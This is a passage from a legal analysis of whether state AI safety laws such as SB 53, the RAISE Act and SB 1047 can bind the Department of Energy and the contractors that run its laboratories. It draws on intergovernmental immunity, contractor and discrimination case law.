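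A state duty imposed directly on a federal agency is invalid even if it is cheap or easy to perform. The licence in *Johnson* cost $3. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit refused to recognise an exception for minor burdens. It had already held in 2010, in a case about two California cities that had banned military recruiters from recruiting people under 18, that a direct regulation is invalid "even if it is no more restrictive than federal law". So California could not save its amendment by copying the Department's existing safety procedures into state law and requiring the Department to follow them, because the Department would then be answerable to California for following its own procedures.

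A one-page report to the state after a dangerous accident might take a federal scientist an hour and help California protect its residents, but this strict rule treats it the same as a ban on the research. Marshall accepted this drawback because judges would otherwise have to decide how much state control over a federal program is too much. For AI, a judge might have to assess whether a 15-day deadline was reasonable for a classified project, or whether six weeks of testing would delay a model too long.

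A federal agency is immune from state regulation even when Congress has passed no law about AI safety, and a state that wants to regulate the agency has to identify a federal waiver. A private AI company that relies on preemption has to identify a federal law that displaces the state's, so it remains subject to the state law if Congress has passed no such law.

The agency needs some federal authority for what it is doing. For the Department of Energy, that authority would normally come from the statutes that give it research functions and the money Congress provides for them. Those statutes do not have to mention frontier models or state law.

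### The mask and identification cases

The most recent test of the rule comes from immigration enforcement. On 20 September 2025, nine days before Newsom signed SB 53, California enacted two laws in response to raids by masked federal agents. The No Secret Police Act banned most face coverings for law enforcement officers on duty. The No Vigilantes Act required officers who were not in uniform to display their agency and a name or badge number when arresting people or controlling crowds. Its exceptions included undercover work, tactical teams and emergencies. Both laws expressly covered federal officers, and knowingly violating the identification rule was a crime.

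The Justice Department sued on 17 November 2025, arguing that the laws regulated the federal government, discriminated against it and endangered officers. On 9 February 2026, Judge Christina Snyder of the federal trial court in Los Angeles blocked the mask ban as discriminatory because it applied to federal and local officers but exempted California's state officers, the Daily Journal reported. She did not block the identification rule. In her view, the government had not shown that its existing identification practices were "essential to federal law enforcement operations", so the rule did not interfere enough with those operations to justify blocking it.

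The federal government appealed the ruling on the identification rule. California's lawyers compared the rule to a speed limit, which generally applies to state and federal officers alike, according to Bloomberg Law's *California ICE Identification Law Draws Ninth Circuit Criticism* (2026). On 22 April, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously barred California from enforcing the rule against federal officers while the appeal continued. "The district court asked the wrong question," Judge Bennett wrote. The degree of interference may matter when a state regulates contractors or other private parties, but not when it regulates the government's own officers. Nor can a state defend such a rule by applying it equally to its own officers.

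California also asked the judges to weigh its public safety concerns. CalMatters (2026) reported that the judges declined because the government's likely success under the Supremacy Clause also decided the public interest question.

In the latest appellate ruling, on 14 October 2026, a unanimous panel held that the identification rule likely violates the Supremacy Clause because it directly regulates federal law enforcement (McMorris, 2026, *Appeals Court Blocks ICE ID Requirement*). Critics said the court never seriously weighed public safety and left people unable to identify the agents who had detained them. On 17 November, Snyder permanently barred California from enforcing either law against federal agents (Velie, 2026, *Judge bars California from unmasking ICE agents*).

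In a similar case, a federal judge ruled on 3 August 2026 that New York could not ban federal agents from covering their faces or require them to wear visible identification, according to KSL's *Judge rules New York can't ban federal agents from wearing face coverings*.

The April opinion is especially useful for SB 53 because the identification law also left those it regulated some room to write their own rules. An agency could protect its officers from prosecution by writing and posting its own identification policy, much as SB 53 leaves developers to write their own frameworks. This did not help the state, because the policy had to require officers to identify themselves, with only narrow exceptions. Bennett described each agency as having to choose between adopting the policy California wanted and exposing its officers to prosecution.

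The judges did not decide whether California could require the policy itself. Snyder had held in February that the government lacked standing to challenge that requirement because it had not shown the kind of injury needed to sue, and the government did not contest this in its request for an injunction. The requirement to post a policy is the closest parallel to SB 53's framework duty, so the April opinion supports the argument against a framework duty but does not settle it, though *Johnson* and *Mayo* make the outcome fairly clear.

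### Could training a model be like turning a street corner?

California would have one argument for its amended AI law that it did not have for the identification law. Bennett stressed that the identification law applied only to law enforcement agencies and their officers, and so regulated conduct "reserved to sovereigns". He contrasted it with general rules about things any citizen could do, and cited the street-corner example from *Johnson*. Because private companies train almost all frontier models, a state lawyer could argue that SB 53 is a general rule about an ordinary commercial activity, and that the Department of Energy should follow it just as a federal driver follows the rules of the road.

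The older cases make this a weak argument. Private people and companies also drive trucks, distribute fertilizer and pollute the air, and the state rules in those cases applied widely to them. The Supreme Court still protected the federal government each time because it was doing these things to carry out its own programs. A court that followed only the April opinion's language about sovereign conduct would have trouble explaining why Florida could not charge its fertilizer fee.

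Holmes's street-corner example is also narrower than a state would need. He suggested only that states might be able to apply rules that affect federal work incidentally. A traffic rule governs how a postal driver turns, but it does not concern the delivery of mail. SB 53's framework concerns the central decisions in an AI project, including how to test a model and whether to use it. An AI laboratory's equivalent of the traffic rule would be a local rule that everyone must leave a burning building when the fire alarm sounds. Federal scientists might well have to follow that rule, even in the middle of a training run.

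Naming federal agencies would also count against the amendment. A court would probably read the general words of the current SB 53 narrowly to avoid the constitutional question, but it could not do that with a law that names federal agencies.

### Prosecuting federal employees

A state might try to avoid the rule by acting against the people who work for an agency. Their main protection comes from *In re Neagle* (1890).

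The Attorney General assigned David Neagle, a deputy US marshal, to protect Supreme Court Justice Stephen Field. David Terry, a former chief justice of California, had threatened Field after losing a case. In 1889 Terry struck Field in Lathrop, California, and Neagle shot Terry dead. California arrested Neagle for murder, but a federal court ordered his release, and the Supreme Court upheld the order.

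The Court held that a state cannot convict a federal officer for an act that federal law authorised, if the officer did no more than was necessary and proper. No statute specifically provided for marshals to guard judges, but the Court found enough authority in the President's constitutional duty to see that the laws are carried out.

This protection differs from the bar on direct regulation. Murder laws are valid, and they apply to federal officers who kill for private reasons, so a court must look at what the officer did and why. When a state directly regulates the government, the law itself is invalid as applied to federal officers, and the court does not need to examine the officer's conduct or motives. In the identification case, the Ninth Circuit said that the *Neagle* standard did not apply and that Snyder had misread an earlier ruling that used it.

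SB 53 has no criminal penalties for developers, so prosecutors would have to use another law. Suppose a Department of Energy employee runs an approved test of a model's hacking abilities, and the model breaks into a hospital's network. If a county prosecutor charged the employee under a state computer crime law, the court would ask whether federal law authorised the test and whether the employee did only what the task reasonably required. An employee who used the model to steal money would have no defence under *Neagle*.

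### An objection from the constitutional text

The Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to apply them despite anything contrary in state law. It does not mention immunity, and some scholars object that it is only a rule about conflicting laws. On this view, if no federal law deals with safety frameworks for AI, a state law requiring one has nothing to conflict with. Congress can pass a statute to protect its agencies, and these scholars think courts should wait for it to do so.

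Defenders of immunity rely on the structure of the Constitution. The legal scholar Charles Black argued in *Structure and Relationship in Constitutional Law* (1969) that *McCulloch* is best understood as an inference from the relationship between the nation and the states rather than a reading of any single clause. The nation could hardly exercise its powers if each state could set conditions on how federal agencies used them. The Department of Energy might have to report the same failure within 72 hours in one state and 15 days in another, and a third state might forbid the project.

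The other part of the reply is political accountability. Marshall observed in *McCulloch* that constituents can vote out a legislature that taxes them too heavily. But when Maryland taxed a national bank, much of the cost fell on people elsewhere who had no vote in Maryland. This point about representation is central to John Hart Ely's reading of the case in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980).

The same is true of an AI project at a federal site in California. Taxpayers in Ohio help pay for it and may benefit from its results, but cannot vote for California's legislators. Californians do elect members of Congress, which can restrict the project or allow states to regulate it. The argument is imperfect, because people who live near the site would suffer most from some kinds of accident but make up a tiny share of the national electorate. Still, they have some say over the Department, which is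 more than Ohio voters have over California's legislature.

Accepting the objection might change fewer results than it seems to, because an agency could argue that the statutes authorising its research implicitly displace state rules that get in the way. Many immunity cases would then become preemption cases. The main change would be that an agency unable to show a conflict would need Congress to pass a statute before it could ignore the state, whereas now the state needs one before it can regulate the agency.

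The Supreme Court has applied the immunity to agencies for so long that a lower court could not abandon it. The objection is a stronger reason not to extend the immunity to private companies. Rubenstein accepts that states may not regulate the federal government directly, but argues that when an even-handed state law burdens federal contractors, any relief should come from Congress through preemption, not from judges expanding the immunity.

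## When does regulating a laboratory contractor amount to regulating the government?

California cannot order the Department of Energy to write a safety framework for its AI models. It is much less clear whether California could give the same order to a company that runs a laboratory for the Department.

The company could argue that it is so close to the government that it shares the government's immunity. The Supreme Court has rejected that argument from contractors at Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Sandia, and it would almost certainly fail again. The company could instead accept that it is a private body, but argue that a state controls the government by controlling how its contractor does federal work. This argument has a better chance, but only against some of the duties in the AI laws.

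### Is the contractor part of the government?

For about a century after *McCulloch*, the Supreme Court interpreted federal immunity broadly. It struck down state taxes on the income of federal employees and on sales to the government because those taxes might make federal work more expensive. It changed course in *James v. Dravo Contracting Co.* (1937), when it upheld, by five votes to four, a West Virginia tax on the gross receipts of a company building locks and dams for the government. The government might end up bearing the cost, but the company owed the tax, and so did other businesses in the state.

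*United States v. Boyd* (1964) applied the same approach to the nuclear complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Two companies worked there for the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy, and Tennessee taxed their use of the Commission's property. The Court upheld the tax and pointed out that the Commission could have run the plant with its own employees but had chosen to hire for-profit companies.

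The contractors in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982) had closer ties to the government than most. Sandia Corporation ran the Sandia laboratories for no fee, did only federally sponsored research, and owned nothing except $1,000 in government bonds. Two other companies did maintenance and construction at Los Alamos. All three paid their bills from bank accounts that held Treasury money, and anything bought under the contracts became federal property at once. Two years into the lawsuit, the government amended the contracts to describe the companies as its agents for certain purposes.

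The U.S. Supreme Court still held unanimously that New Mexico could tax the contractors. A contractor shares the government's immunity from tax only if the two are so closely connected that a court "cannot realistically" view them as separate, at least for the activity being taxed. Federal officials did not run the companies' daily operations, and the companies bought goods in their own names, mostly without seeking approval for each purchase. The Court gave the contract amendments little weight because officials could otherwise change the scope of a constitutional immunity by changing a few words in a contract.

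Some private bodies meet the test. The Court has treated the American Red Cross as an arm of the government. In 1954 it held that Arkansas could not tax certain purchases by a Navy contractor, because the orders named the government as the buyer, the contractor did not owe the price, and officials had to approve each transaction. A company can therefore be treated as the government for one activity while remaining separate for everything else.

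A laboratory contractor might use the 1954 case to argue that it trains a model purely as the Department's agent. It would have to show that federal officials approved the details of the training and left it little independent role. Under the usual management and operating contract, the Department approves the project but the contractor's scientists decide how to carry it out, so the contractor would look much more like Sandia Corporation in the 1982 case. A joint venture that only runs a laboratory would have the same difficulty, because that was also all Sandia Corporation did.

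The *New Mexico* test comes from tax cases, but appeals judges have also applied it to regulation. The government also tends to distinguish itself from its contractors when they are sued. Contractors invoke "derivative sovereign immunity" when they have followed federal instructions. In 2025 the government told the Supreme Court that this immunity is only a defence to liability and does not spare them a trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Rejects Contractor Immunity in Decade-Old Detention Fight* (2025).

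### The fall at the Portsmouth plant

The contractor's better argument rests largely on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988). Goodyear ran the federally owned Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Ohio, which made nuclear fuel for the Navy. In 1980 Esto Miller, a mechanic, caught a glove on a bolt sticking out of a scaffold, fell and broke an ankle. Miller received about $9,000 in workers' compensation and applied for more, because Ohio law added 15% to 50% when an employer had broken a specific state safety rule, and one such rule banned projecting parts on scaffolds.

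Goodyear objected that the extra award was a way of enforcing Ohio's safety code at a federal plant, and the federal government agreed. The Court ruled for Miller by six votes to two, but much of the reasoning in Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion favours contractors.

Marshall wrote that the Supremacy Clause protects a federally owned facility doing federal work from direct state regulation, even when a private contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly authorises the regulation. He relied on *Hancock v. Train*, a case about Kentucky permits for federal sites, including the contractor-run uranium plant at Paducah. Marshall added that the protection applies even when the state could not close the facility down, because a state that orders compliance with its rules claims power "to dictate the manner in which the federal function is carried out", just as it does when it demands a permit.

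Marshall's statement was not strictly necessary to the result. The Court did not decide whether the extra award counted as direct regulation. It held that a 1936 federal statute allowed states to apply their workers' compensation laws on federal property, and that those laws included awards like Ohio's. Miller would still have won if Marshall had said that contractor-run plants have no protection at all. A state could therefore call the statement *dictum*, a remark that later courts do not have to follow.

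Lower courts are unlikely to dismiss the statement so easily. Marshall presented it as the holding of *Hancock* and answered the opposing reading in a footnote. The two dissenters agreed with the statement, so all eight justices who took part accepted that a contractor-run plant has the same protection as any other federal facility.

The justices disagreed about whether a financial penalty is a form of regulation. Marshall thought that making a company pay extra after an accident was much less intrusive than commanding it to follow the rules, because the company could choose to ignore the rules and pay. Justice Byron White replied in dissent that states often enforce rules through fines, and that Ohio's safety code contained more than 200 pages of detailed instructions. Most of SB 53's duties would count as direct regulation even on Marshall's view, because the law commands developers to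 act and fines the large ones if they do not. A whistleblower's claim for compensation is closer to Miller's award.

### How can the tax cases and *Goodyear* both be right?

New Mexico could tax Sandia Corporation as a private company, but Goodyear could invoke federal immunity when Ohio tried to enforce state safety rules. The two decisions are consistent because a tax takes money from the contractor but leaves it free to run the laboratory as the government wants, while a safety rule changes how people at the laboratory do their work, whoever pays for the change. The Court in *New Mexico* also noted that even a neutral tax on a contractor would be invalid if it substantially interfered with the government's activities.

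*North Dakota v. United States* (1990) makes this explanation harder to apply, because it concerned regulation. North Dakota required out-of-state companies that sold liquor to military bases to label each bottle and report their shipments. The state wanted to keep cheap liquor meant for the bases out of the local market. Because of the labelling rule, five of six suppliers stopped selling to the bases, and the sixth raised its prices by up to $20.50 a case.

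The Court upheld both rules, but no opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four justices that a neutral law regulating the government's suppliers does not regulate the government, whatever burdens it causes. If those burdens are too heavy, Congress can displace the law. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed only with the result. Justice William Brennan and three others thought a state law should also fail if it actually and substantially interferes with a federal program, and would have struck down the labelling rule.

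*North Dakota* does not overrule *Goodyear*. The liquor companies sold a product to the military but did not run a base. White and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had dissented in *Goodyear* because they thought even the extra award went too far at a federal plant, yet both joined Stevens's opinion in *North Dakota* two years later. They evidently saw a difference between regulating a supplier and regulating the operation of a federal facility.

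The same difference would matter for AI. A company that trains a model in its own data center and sells it to the Department resembles the liquor suppliers, but *Goodyear* is the closer case if a contractor's employees train the model on the Department's computer in the Department's building.

### How have appeals courts drawn the line?

*Boeing Co. v. Movassaghi* (2014) is the most useful appeals case for a laboratory in California. It concerned the Santa Susana Field Laboratory near Los Angeles, where contractors had tested rockets and nuclear reactors. Boeing owned most of the site, and the Department of Energy had hired it to clean up radioactive contamination. California passed a law setting how clean this particular site had to be. The Ninth Circuit struck the law down, partly because it dictated how Boeing did its work for the federal government.

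California had replaced the Department's decision about how much contamination to remove with its own, although the law was addressed to whoever did the cleanup and the Department would still have been free to spend its money elsewhere. The case also suggests that a state can regulate federal work too directly even on land the government does not own.

*GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) concerned a California law that banned companies from operating private detention facilities, including those that held people for federal immigration authorities. A larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges held that the ban probably violated the Supremacy Clause. The law regulated only private companies, but the federal government relied on them for immigration detention, and the state could not take away its choice to use them. The dissenters saw the law as an even-handed rule for private business.

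#### The New Jersey detention case

The disagreement is clearest in the Third Circuit's *CoreCivic, Inc. v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025). New Jersey had banned state bodies, local governments and private companies from making or renewing contracts to hold people for immigration violations. CoreCivic ran a detention center in Elizabeth, near Newark airport, and wanted to renew its federal contract. The nearest alternative that federal officials considered suitable was more than 250 miles away.

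Judge Stephanos Bibas, writing for two of the three judges, held that the ban directly regulated the federal government even though its text applied only to others. He reasoned that only the federal government buys immigration detention, so a ban on selling it is in substance a ban on buying it, and that the law interfered substantially with a core federal function. He relied partly on *Goodyear* and warned that, on New Jersey's theory, all fifty states could forbid companies to build weapons for the military, a point the state's lawyer had conceded at the hearing.

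Judge Thomas Ambro dissented, arguing that a law regulates the federal government directly only if it applies to the government or to a body that meets the *New Mexico* test. A law that applies only to private companies would be an indirect regulation, even if it greatly affected federal work. Ambro thought preemption was the right way to deal with such laws, because Congress is better placed than judges to decide which federal interests should override state law. He also argued that judges cannot tell consistently when a burden becomes a prohibition, and noted that the federal government's own lawyer had been unable to define the difference.

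The two judges also disagreed about a 1958 Supreme Court decision that struck down a California law requiring railway and trucking companies to get state approval before charging the federal government reduced rates. Bibas treated the decision as proof that regulating a contractor can amount to regulating the government. Ambro replied that the law failed because it conflicted with federal statutes and regulations that required officials to negotiate those rates. The opinion in *North Dakota* explains the decision as Ambro does, which favours his reading. The 1958 Court also said expressly that the case did not involve safety rules for contractors where no federal rule conflicts with them, so the decision gives a laboratory operator only modest help against SB 53.

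Bibas described the ruling as narrow. It covers a ban on contracting in a market where the federal government is the only buyer, and he left open how courts should treat neutral conditions on contractors. SB 53 imposes conditions, and most buyers of frontier AI models are private, so the ruling does not directly apply to it. A law that prohibited anyone from training models for nuclear weapons research would be much closer to what the ruling covers.

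#### The Tacoma detention center

Washington State has had more success, in two cases about a GEO detention center in Tacoma. In *Nwauzor v. The GEO Group, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held 2–1 that the state's minimum wage applied to immigration detainees whom GEO paid, usually $1 a day, for jobs such as cooking and cleaning. GEO owed $23.2 million in back pay and profits. The wage law made the work program more expensive, but it did not control whom the federal government detained or where. GEO's contract with the government also counted against it. In a later statement, three Ninth Circuit judges described the trial court's finding that GEO had to pay the state minimum wage as consistent with that contract.

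Judge Mark Bennett dissented, and when the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in August 2025, three other judges endorsed most of his reasoning. One dissent warned that any state could now impair any federal policy, however important, as long as it regulated contractors instead of the government itself. Bennett also wrote the April 2026 opinion on California's identification law. That opinion left open the possibility that the degree of interference matters when a state regulates contractors.

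Less than a week after that refusal, the Ninth Circuit ruled on state health and safety rules at the same center in *The GEO Group v. Inslee* (2025). A trial judge had blocked some of the rules. According to Bloomberg Tax's *GEO Group's Injunction to Halt State Oversight Comes Undone* (2025), the appeals court lifted the block because immunity either did not apply or the judge had analysed it incorrectly. The Ninth Circuit later refused to rehear the case, over a dissent by Judge Patrick Bumatay, in *The GEO Group v. Inslee* (2026).

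GEO asked the Supreme Court to hear both cases, and on 7 December 2026 the Court declined without giving reasons, according to IANS's *US top court leaves detainee pay ruling intact* (2026). The refusal leaves both rulings in force in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers, including California. It does not mean the justices agree with the rulings, and it sets no precedent elsewhere.

A recent sale may limit how much the Tacoma rulings help states. Focal News reported in *Supreme Court Lets Washington Regulate Tacoma ICE Detention Center* (2026) that the federal government bought the detention center for $453 million weeks before the Supreme Court's decision. While GEO owned the building, the state was regulating a private facility with a federal customer. Now the center is a federally owned facility that does federal work, like the site Marshall described in *Goodyear* and most laboratories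 that contractors run for the Department of Energy. If Washington tries to enforce its health and safety rules there, the courts may have to decide how much ownership matters.

### Rubenstein's case for state power and the government's reply

Rubenstein argues that states have broad authority over federal contractors. Contractors rarely become part of the government by performing a contract, so the ban on direct regulation usually does not protect them. States may apply neutral health, safety, employment and consumer protection rules to contractors as they do to other companies, even if the government pays more as a result. Rubenstein adds that federal officials may sometimes welcome state oversight because it reduces their own burden.

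Rubenstein accepts that federal law may displace a neutral state rule that overrides a federal contracting decision or punishes a contractor for doing what the federal government specifically told it to do. But he thinks *Newsom* and *CoreCivic* applied immunity too broadly.

A good political argument for this view builds on Marshall's point about voters in *McCulloch*. When a law also applies to local companies, those companies and their employees have reason to resist it if it becomes too onerous, and opposition led legislators to cut SB 53's penalties. The same pressure protects a national laboratory, at least from duties that burden companies as much as they burden the laboratory.

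The argument is less convincing for a federally owned laboratory. Rubenstein cites *Goodyear* as a case where a state successfully applied its law to a contractor, but Ohio won because Congress had authorised workers' compensation laws on federal property. No federal statute appears to do the same for AI safety laws. Rubenstein does not discuss the Court's statement that federally owned facilities are shielded from direct state regulation even when contractors run them. Unlike a company that controls its own AI plans, a laboratory contractor may also need the Department's permission to change its plans to suit a state law.

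For more than forty years, the federal government has argued for wider immunity, saying that courts should look at what a state law does to federal work and not just at whom it names. It brought the *New Mexico* case and later supported the contractors in *Goodyear*, *CoreCivic* and *Nwauzor*. In *Nwauzor*, the Trump administration warned that the ruling could end the detainee work program, according to Bloomberg Law's *GEO Group Denied Rehearing of $23.2 Million Wage Verdict* (2025).

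If effects alone were enough to defeat a state law, however, almost any state law could fail. A higher minimum wage might close a program, and a strict building code might delay a computer hall by a year. The better approach for a laboratory, between the two positions, is to let a state regulate the contractor's own business affairs, even if this somewhat burdens the Department, but not decide how the federal work is done. This approach fits *Goodyear*, the tax cases and most of the Ninth Circuit's decisions. It would also lead to different results for different parts of SB 53.

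### Which AI duties would control federal work?

No court has applied these cases to an AI safety law, so the results in the table are predictions. The predictions are for a private contractor that trains a frontier model for the Department of Energy at a federally owned laboratory and is large enough for each duty to apply. The table lists the duties from least to most intrusive.

| Duty | What it would control at the laboratory | Closest case | Likely result |
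|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting whistleblowers (SB 53) | How the contractor treats its own staff | *Nwauzor* | Valid |
| Reporting incidents (SB 53, RAISE Act) | What the contractor tells the state after something goes wrong | *North Dakota* | Probably valid, but less so if the information belongs to the Department |
| Publishing a framework (SB 53, RAISE Act) | What the contractor must plan and disclose about federal work | Between *North Dakota* and *Goodyear* | Doubtful |
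| Following the framework (SB 53, RAISE Act) | When and how staff may use a federal model | *Boeing* | Probably invalid where it would override federal instructions |
| Shutdown capability and limits on release (SB 1047) | How staff build the system, and whether anyone may use it | *Goodyear* and *Newsom* | Almost certainly invalid |

A judge who agreed with Ambro would not need this ranking. Every duty in the table applies to private developers, so none would directly regulate the government unless the contractor met the *New Mexico* test. The Department would have to rely on preemption instead.

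#### Whistleblower protection

A laboratory contractor hires, supervises and dismisses its own employees. In *New Mexico*, the government argued that those employees had no claim against it over workplace grievances. If an engineer reports that a model is dangerously good at designing pathogens and the contractor demotes her for it, a state court can award her compensation without telling the Department what to do with the model.

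The position would change if the Department made the decision. If federal officials withdrew the engineer's security clearance and the contractor had to take her off the project, a court that held the contractor liable would in effect be reviewing a federal security decision. SB 53's protection would also be awkward to apply if the engineer disclosed classified information to a state official.

#### Incident reports

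*North Dakota* gives states good support for reporting rules. The liquor companies had to report their shipments to the state, and even Brennan, who would have struck down the labelling rule, accepted this requirement. A report also comes after the event, so if a laboratory's model evades its operators' control, the contractor can tell California within 15 days and still investigate and repair the fault as the Department wishes.

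But a laboratory contractor, unlike a liquor company reporting its own sales, would be reporting on a federal project. The Department may own the records and have good reasons for limiting who sees them. If the contractor needs federal permission to file a report, it cannot comply by itself, and penalising it for not filing would put pressure on the Department. California's case is therefore strongest when the contractor already controls the information and can release it. New York's 72-hour deadline would be harder to defend, because it leaves officials less time to check a report for sensitive material.

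The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are more intrusive than incident reports. A contractor might go years without a reportable incident, but it would still have to send the state regular assessments of how the laboratory was using its models.

#### Publishing a framework

A contractor could publish some parts of a framework without much difficulty because they concern its own organisation. It could name the managers responsible for safety and explain how it trains staff to recognise dangerous capabilities.

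Other parts, such as how the developer secures model weights and decides whether to use a model in-house, concern the federal project. At a laboratory, the Department may set the security rules and decide on in-house use. The contractor would then have to describe federal policy to the public, or invent a separate policy for decisions it does not make.

California would answer that North Dakota was allowed to require labels on liquor bound for military bases, and that a framework is the same kind of disclosure, only longer. But SB 53 also requires the developer to have procedures on subjects the state has chosen. If the model belongs to the Department, a court following *Goodyear* would probably see that requirement as state supervision of a federal facility. A company that also trains commercial models elsewhere in California would still need a framework for those.

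New York's disclosure statement requires much less information, but a contractor would have to file it before starting work, which makes it similar to the permit Kentucky demanded in *Hancock*. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reasoned in 1985 that enforcing a permit requirement against contractors at a federal site would have the same effect as enforcing it against the government.

#### Following the framework

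Suppose a contractor's framework promises outside tests of every new model, but the Department directs the laboratory to start using a new model immediately. If the contractor obeys, it breaks its framework and may face a fine. If it waits for the tests, state law has delayed a federal project.

This is close to *Boeing* because state law would override a federal decision about how the contractor does the work it was hired for. The contractor wrote the promise itself, but that does not help much because SB 53 makes the promise enforceable.

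California can answer that SB 53 leaves the details of a framework to the developer, so the contractor could write that it will test every model first unless the Department directs otherwise. It could then follow both the Department's instruction and its own framework, which would weaken the argument for immunity. Such a clause would leave the state with little control over the decisions that matter most. But the contractor would still have to honour its framework whenever the Department had given no instruction, for example when its own managers decided to skip a test to save money. A state could much more easily defend enforcing the law in those cases.

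#### Shutdown and release under SB 1047

SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have regulated how developers built part of the system. A laboratory might want to be able to shut its models down anyway. But if the Department had decided that a particular system must keep running, for instance because it monitored a reactor, the contractor could not have obeyed both the Department and the state. Under *Goodyear*, an order to comply with state safety rules at a federal plant is an attempt to dictate how the government does its work, and the shutdown requirement would have been such an order.

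The limits on release would have gone further, by giving California a say in whether the Department could receive and use a model that its own laboratory had trained. The Department might reasonably accept a risk that the state would not, for example if it needed a model with dangerous biological knowledge to prepare for an attack. As in *Newsom*, a rule addressed to a private company would have taken an option away from the federal government.

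The bill's clause on federal contracts would have removed some of these conflicts. It would not have covered a laboratory's duties as the operator of a computing cluster, such as being able to shut down a customer's resources. If the Department had awarded a university team time on the cluster, a state order to cut the team off would have reversed a federal decision about who may use a federal computer.

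## Could a contractor argue that the laws discriminate against federal work?

A contractor that cannot show that a state is controlling federal work may still be able to argue discrimination. A state may not treat the federal government, or those who deal with it, worse than it treats comparable parties. Because this rule protects contractors directly, a contractor does not have to prove that it is part of the government or that the state law interferes with a federal program, but it must identify a party that the state treats better.

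The discrimination argument is very weak against California's SB 53, which favours no group. It is stronger against New York's RAISE Act, which exempts a state-backed computing consortium. No court appears to have considered the argument against either law, and the closest precedents concern nuclear cleanup and pensions.

### The Hanford compensation law

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Washington* (2022). It concerned Hanford, a federal site in Washington State that made plutonium for nuclear weapons and is now being cleaned up, which is expected to take decades. According to the federal government's brief (Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, *Brief for the Petitioner*), about 400 Department of Energy employees oversaw some 10,000 contract workers, who did most of the daily work. State inspectors also visited regularly, and two private companies handled radioactive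 waste next to the site.

Workers in Washington who fall ill normally have to prove that their job probably caused the illness, and they have two years to claim. In 2018 the state changed both rules, but only for Hanford's federal contract workers. If one of them developed a listed condition, such as a respiratory disease or one of many cancers, the law presumed that work at Hanford had caused it. The employer could rebut this only with clear and convincing evidence. Workers qualified after a single eight-hour shift at the listed parts of the site, and they could claim at any point in their life. The Department of Energy paid most workers' claims directly and reimbursed contractors for the rest.

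Washington defended the law as a response to dangerous work. Duff explains in *Justices overturn Washington workers' compensation law* that cleanup workers are more likely to contract certain diseases, but it can be hard to prove what caused a particular person's illness. Prelogar and colleagues, representing the federal government, replied that the law's coverage did not depend on how dangerous a person's work was. For example, they said, it covered a contractor's accountant who spent one shift in an office away from the worst contamination, but not state inspectors who regularly entered the most contaminated areas.

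The Court ruled unanimously for the federal government. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the law applied, on its face, only to people who worked directly or indirectly for the United States. It therefore imposed costs on the government that state and private employers did not bear.

Washington also relied on a 1936 statute that lets states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal property. The Court had based its decision in *Goodyear* on that statute, and two lower courts had accepted Washington's defence. The Supreme Court rejected it because a waiver of federal immunity must be clear, and the statute could reasonably mean that states may extend only their general laws to federal sites. Breyer asked what would otherwise stop Washington from giving its residents especially generous benefits entirely at federal expense.

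By the time of the ruling, Washington had replaced the law. The new version covered people working at a "radiological hazardous waste facility", whether or not they worked for the United States, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*. The Court still decided the case because the federal government hoped to recover or avoid paying between $17 million and $37 million in claims under the old law, Courthouse News reported. The Court did not rule on the new version.

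The replacement suggests that a state can regulate a danger that exists mainly at a federal site by describing the danger and applying the same rule to everyone who works with it. A description that fits only one federal site would still be risky. In *Boeing*, the Ninth Circuit struck down California's cleanup law partly because it set a stricter standard for Santa Susana than for other sites.

### Choosing the comparison group

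The comparison was easy in the Hanford case because the law named federal work, but it is harder when a state law applies to almost everyone and exempts only a few.

Michigan taxed most pensions but exempted those of retired state and local government employees. Paul Davis, a retired federal employee, sued for a refund. Michigan taxed about 4.5 million people and exempted about 130,000 retired state employees, so Davis was treated no worse than most of the state's residents.

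He still won, by eight votes to one, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Davis v. Michigan Department of the Treasury* (1989). The Court compared federal retirees with retired state employees, not with the general public, and held that only "significant differences between the two classes" could justify the tax. Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that the danger of discrimination is greatest when a state benefits itself and those closely connected to it. He relied on a 1960 case in which Texas taxed companies that leased federal land more heavily than those that leased state land. That tax was invalid even though some tenants of private land paid as much as the federal tenants.

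Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He thought federal retirees were protected from an excessive tax increase because millions of voters paid the same tax and would resist it. He wrote that the immunity was not "a most favored nation provision" that entitled federal employees to the best treatment a state gave anyone.

The Court went further in *Dawson v. Steager* (2019). West Virginia exempted the pensions of certain state and local police officers, firefighters and deputy sheriffs, but taxed James Dawson's pension from the US Marshals Service. The state pointed out that the exempt group was small and that most of its own retirees paid the tax too. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for a unanimous Court that Dawson had to be compared with the people who received the exemption, however few they were.

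The Court looked at how the state had defined the exempted group to decide whether Dawson was similar to the retirees in it. West Virginia had defined the group by the jobs people used to do, and Dawson's job had been much the same. If the state had exempted everyone over a certain age, the right comparison would have been with federal retirees over that age. West Virginia also suggested that its real aim was to help people with smaller pensions, but the Court would not consider this because the statute did not mention pension size.

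Both decisions treated the state's reasons for favouring its own retirees as irrelevant. The Third Circuit, however, devoted a section of its 2025 ruling on New Jersey's detention ban to finding that the state had meant to obstruct federal work. Rubenstein objects that a legislature with many members rarely has a single motive, and that a motive test gives judges wide discretion in characterising a law.

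*Davis* and *Dawson* do not completely settle whether a hostile motive could invalidate a law that treats federal and other work equally, because in both cases the state offered a good motive as an excuse for unequal treatment. But Rubenstein's reading fits the decisions better, because in each the Court judged the law by the distinction the legislature had drawn. A motive test would probably not help an AI contractor much anyway, because legislators in California and New York had private AI companies in mind.

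### Why SB 53 is hard to attack

SB 53's duties do not depend on the customer. A company that trains a frontier model for the Department of Energy has the same duties as a company that trains one for banks, except where its federal contract strictly conflicts with the law. SB 53 is closer to Washington's replacement law than to the one the Supreme Court struck down.

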